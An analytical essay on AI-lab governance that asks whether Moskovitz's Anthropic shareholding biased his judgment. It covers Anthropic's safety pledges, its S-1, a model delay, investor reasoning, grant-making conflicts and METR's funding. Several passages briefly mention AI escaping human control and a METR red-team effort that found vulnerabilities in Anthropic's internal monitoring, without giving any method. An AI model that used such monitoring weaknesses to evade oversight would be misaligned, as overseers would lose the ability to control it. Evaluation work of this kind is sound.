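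Coxon worked at Anthropic and quit over what he saw there, so his warning deserves more weight than an outsider's. But he is one person in a company of more than 5,000, and he reportedly objects to building advanced AI at all under present conditions. His objection is therefore relevant to the second and third claims, but is little help in judging whether Google or OpenAI is more careful. Three other former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew, which is more relevant to the first claim.

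Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is more likely than any other company "to get everyone killed". This is a second-hand report, and nobody has surveyed the field to find out how common the view is. Anthropic could also be the most careful lab and still be the most likely to cause a disaster, if it is the closest to building something dangerous.

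A public statement made a similar argument the day before the share sale. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced this "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed it within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

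### The "race to the top"

Anthropic answers these critics by pointing to its influence on others. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by getting companies to compete on safety. Amodei (2026) makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that the risks are not fixed and that, with many companies able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

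This defends the third claim, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others followed. Williams and Freund credit the frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments deserve part of the credit, since the companies SaferAI rated had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their policies.

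But companies can also copy a rival's retreat. By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, some citing what competitors might do. It is not clear that Anthropic caused this, though Williams and Freund had feared that its rewrite would give others an excuse. The race to the top seems to have led companies to publish policies and run tests, which require relatively little sacrifice, but there is no sign yet that it has made them more willing to stop, since a company that stops could lose its position.

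### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's S-1 is informative because a company can be sued for misleading investors. After a close reading, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wanted the rest of its proposals to apply across the industry. He said its core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the document.

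On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The delay counts against the most pessimistic reading of the S-1 and fits the policy's statement that Anthropic may pause even where it has not promised to.

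How much the delay counts depends on what Anthropic delayed, and press accounts differ. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release, as did CyberScoop, while ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay in training. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the model, but Anthropic's researchers could still use it to build the next one, which is what the protesters fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose on the news, so the delay had little apparent cost and investors have not yet had to choose between Anthropic's caution and its lead.

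## Whether the stake discredits his judgment

Critics of Moskovitz's stake argue that his praise of Anthropic deserves less weight, that his financial interest could influence Open Philanthropy's grants, and that evaluators and critics who depend on his money cannot judge the company freely. Writers on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, have made all three arguments, though most of them share his fear of AI. Political opponents of AI safety groups have also made the arguments about grants and evaluators.

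### How much to discount his praise

One EA Forum commenter applied the argument to the whole EA movement, saying that people whose allies hold a fortune in Anthropic shares may go easy on the company, be harder on OpenAI, or slant their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. The commenter would not trust the movement's opinion of cryptocurrency or Asana either, and thought that an outsider who learns of such an interest may fairly ask the movement to prove that it isn't biased. The argument fits Moskovitz better, because he owned shares himself.

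A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a discount works. Suppose a neutral observer would praise a careful company 80 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent of the time. A listener who starts at even odds and hears praise should then be 80 percent confident that the company is careful. Now suppose a shareholder would praise the careful company 95 percent of the time and the careless one 70 percent. After hearing the shareholder's praise, the listener's confidence should be

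0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58 percent.

The shareholder's praise is still weak evidence for the company and never becomes evidence against it. But criticism from the shareholder is stronger evidence than criticism from the neutral observer, and should make the listener 86 percent confident that the company is careless (0.30 ÷ 0.35) rather than 80 percent.

Moskovitz's defenders have good replies to the charge of greed: he was already rich, he gives his money away, and he parted with the shares in early 2025. At the $500 million Forbes reported, the stake was worth less than 5 percent of his personal fortune. But a higher share price may still enlarge a fund whose grants he directs, and he has other interests that he could not transfer with the shares.

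Apart from the money, Moskovitz's reputation and friendships could also bias him in Anthropic's favor. He had already supported OpenAI with a grant that many people in AI safety came to regret. If he decided that Anthropic was reckless too, he would have to accept that he had helped two reckless labs. A critic on LessWrong also wrote that Karnofsky had advised him to invest, and if that is right, the advice came from the husband of one of Anthropic's founders. These interests probably matter more today than the money does, and they would matter almost as much if he had never owned a share.

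### Tallinn's case for investing, and Wei Dai's refusal

Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 round, has defended such investments at more length than Moskovitz has. In a LessWrong discussion, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said Moskovitz's policy had been similar in practice. He argued that prominent AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing them changes little. He added that he can give more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares pay best.

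The last reason is the most interesting, and it can hold even if AI shares do no better on average than other investments. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one unit if it is slow. AI shares return ten times the investment in the fast case and nothing in the slow one, while an ordinary investment returns five times in both. The expected good per dollar invested is

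- AI shares: ½ × 10 × 3 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 15
- ordinary investment: ½ × 5 × 3 + ½ × 5 × 1 = 10

The AI shares do 50% more good, provided the investor can sell them in time. Tallinn admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell and that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. In this example, the advantage disappears if the money comes too late in a third of the fast cases. Anthropic's public offering reduces this problem for whoever holds Moskovitz's old shares.

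The calculation also assumes that the investment does not make AI more dangerous, so Tallinn needs his claim that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. He thought venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories, perhaps at a better valuation. The critic he was debating largely accepted this. But Tallinn also thought that the founders didn't want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy, and that having investors who shared their concerns may have helped them recruit. If so, he and Moskovitz gave Anthropic credibility with the safety researchers it wanted to hire, which ordinary investors could not have done.

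The critic also objected that investing in a company looks like endorsing its existence and makes it socially harder to criticize the company publicly later. The critic suggested that investors with doubts should publish them before investing, so that prospective employees could take them into account. If Moskovitz had done this, outsiders could also have compared his doubts with his later statements.

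Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer, had a chance to invest in Anthropic and declined, which left him with less to donate. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech". His choice shows that someone in a similar position foresaw the danger of bias and thought it serious enough to give up a large return, though it doesn't prove that the shares biased Moskovitz.

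Tallinn conceded that he too had hesitated because he did not want to signal approval, and that his critics had a fair point if one judges the policy rather than the single act. If everyone who fears AI reasons that somebody else would fund the lab anyway, together they fund it. Still, he did not think it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined.

### Who decides on the grants

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI specialists on loan to the Biden administration might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such case. Ben Buchanan came to the White House from a Georgetown University think tank that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.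 He helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

This case shows how far Moskovitz's grants can reach, but it is poor evidence that the stake discredits his judgment. Open Philanthropy began funding the think tank two years before Anthropic existed, and chip limits help every American lab against its Chinese rivals. The newspaper itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

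Holly Elmore makes a more direct accusation. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and has said that Coefficient Giving will not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). A simpler explanation is that Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving's staff disagree with her. He had kept his distance from the campaign for a pause, and a funder with no shares in any lab could have turned her down for the same reason.

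It is easier to establish whether Moskovitz could block a grant in order to protect Anthropic. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and would not enter new ones by default. In the EA Forum argument that followed, Moskovitz said that he had only a "(non-controlling) vote" on Open Philanthropy's board and would happily leave the board. He wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors for Open Philanthropy's more unusual causes, and that he wanted "agency over our grants".

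The two statements are compatible. Open Philanthropy could recommend what it liked, but for many causes it could send its recommendations only to the foundation, whose board the couple control. So his lack of control over Open Philanthropy did little to limit his control over the money.

His comments also show why he used that control. He was tired of finding that he had paid to give a platform to people he loathed, and he wanted to fund only what he could stand behind. He accepted a critic's report that his decisions had a "chilling effect", though he had not intended one and said he would try to reduce it. The argument was about controversial speakers and neglected causes, not Anthropic, but a grantee who watched it could reasonably conclude that displeasing him was risky and go easy on Anthropic without being asked. One newcomer to the field reported second-hand on LessWrong, without naming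 anyone, that a few people had complained that Open Philanthropy's concern for Anthropic led it to make campaigning for safety policies harder.

### Rules for the staff

Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy was fairly strict about employees, according to its public summary. Staff who investigated grants had to list relationships and financial interests that might matter, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decided what each conflict required, from telling the other approvers to bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Employees could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

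The summary covers "team members" and does not mention investments held by the funders whose money they give away. An employee with a spouse at Anthropic would have had to disclose the relationship before investigating a related grant, but the summary includes no such requirement for a funder who owned part of the company. The full internal policy may go further. If it doesn't, the main protection is that staff choose most grants before the couple see them, and that protection is weaker if staff can guess what the couple will reject.

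Luke Muehlhauser, who had a similar overlap, resigned from Anthropic's board because the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy. Some observers thought he had given up the more valuable of his two jobs. One saw no conflict, and argued that if an Anthropic director can't comfortably advocate strong regulation, something is wrong at Anthropic. Another noted that the few policy efforts Open Philanthropy funded were mostly ones Anthropic supported, such as research on testing AI models, and saw no change in its approach when he left.

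Muehlhauser's resignation suggests that people inside Open Philanthropy took the problem seriously. It also makes Moskovitz's choice harder to defend. Muehlhauser had a vote on the company's board and Moskovitz did not, but Moskovitz had shares and much more say over the grants, and he remained an observer until at least October 2025.

### Is METR on Anthropic's payroll?

In September 2026, Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass, attacked METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. He said Amodei had proposed METR as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. Bass argued that METR depends on organisations that Good Ventures funds, and that Good Ventures depends on its Anthropic stock, and he concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

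Taken literally, this is false. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. That rule used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *quick takes* that it was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

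There is little evidence for the indirect route through Good Ventures either. METR's first large source of money was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million. METR's *Updates* page reports roughly $71 million more in commitments over the six months to August 2026. The donors METR names include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz may still have contributed something, because the list also mentions "many others" and a pooled fund can pass on anyone's money, but nothing public shows that METR depends on him.

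MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, depends on Moskovitz's money. Its *Financial Transparency* page lists four donations from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, totalling $20.0 million. More than three quarters of that came through two public charities that manage donor-advised funds, so most of it would not appear in Good Ventures' own tax returns. MATS does not grade AI companies, but many of the people it trains will go on to study them. The charge that Moskovitz's money could discourage criticism is more plausible for MATS than for METR.

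METR has older links to Moskovitz's circle. An EA Forum commenter noted that Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. According to METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page, Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The commenter did not consider METR independent but could not name an organisation better placed to do the work.

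Bass would have had a better case if he had looked at Anthropic's other early investors, such as Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Among its donors, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Schmidt and his wife. METR does not say how much either gave, and with so many other donors it could probably survive losing both.

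METR's publications also fit badly with the idea that it protects Anthropic. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. On 5 November it published a review of what Anthropic had said about the risks of automated AI research. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The group behind that finding was probably METR, and the timing was awkward for Anthropic, whose share offering was two weeks away.

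The companies have leverage over METR because they control its access to models and information, and they would have it even if Moskovitz had never invested. They give METR free use of their models, and METR's most valuable reviews require confidential information that a company could refuse to share. Barnes acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example.

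Another EA Forum writer made a more careful version of Bass's argument, saying that an evaluator that depends on a company's wealth gradually loses the ability to publish findings that threaten the company, even if everyone involved is honest. The same would happen to a research institute if a drug maker paid it to test the company's drugs. The writer was thinking of Anthropic's employees, who are about to have far more to give away than Moskovitz. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company. METR refuses that money, but Transformer found that several other safety groups had no published policy on it.

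### What bias would predict

If the stake had distorted Moskovitz's judgment, we would expect him to have rated Anthropic higher than independent experts do, kept quiet when it disappointed him, and become more critical after he gave up the shares.

Moskovitz could think well of Anthropic without being biased, since the Future of Life Institute's experts, who had no shares to protect, also ranked the company first. He even embarrassed Anthropic by saying that Amodei had promised not to push the frontier forward. He seems to have said this during the dispute over Claude 3 in 2024, when he still owned the shares. That makes it better evidence of his independence than anything he has said since the transfer, though the remark is known only second-hand.

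He did become more critical after giving up the shares, as the bias theory predicts, but the timing is weak evidence for it. About twenty months passed between the transfer and his statement of November 2026. In that time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its development sped up, and he seems to have left the boardroom. Any of these could explain the change. If leaving the boardroom freed him to speak, then loyalty or confidentiality, rather than money, had been holding him back.

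People who reject the charge of bias can point to the November statement. Courts give extra weight to a statement against interest, one that would harm the speaker if acted on, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when doubts about its growth could lower the price most, Moskovitz called for the company to slow down.

But he no longer stood to lose any of his own money. The nonprofit that holds the shares could have lost some, and if he directs its grants, the statement went against his interest as a philanthropist. Even that loss would probably have been small, because he asked every frontier lab to slow down, and a shared slowdown need not hurt Anthropic's position against its rivals. Anthropic then put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,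 urges AI guardrails*, and its shares went up.

By November, his call was also no longer unusual. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had publicly asked AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Moskovitz went further only in telling Anthropic to stop racing. He may also have gained from the statement, because it put some distance between him and the company. Anthropic's old allies in the safety movement were turning against it, as Nolan describes, and its success was about to make his investment famous.

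A grant would be a better test of his independence than another statement. Coefficient Giving could fund PauseAI US, or another campaign for binding limits on every frontier lab, including Anthropic. A successful campaign might well lower the value of the shares he gave away, and Elmore would have to withdraw her charge.
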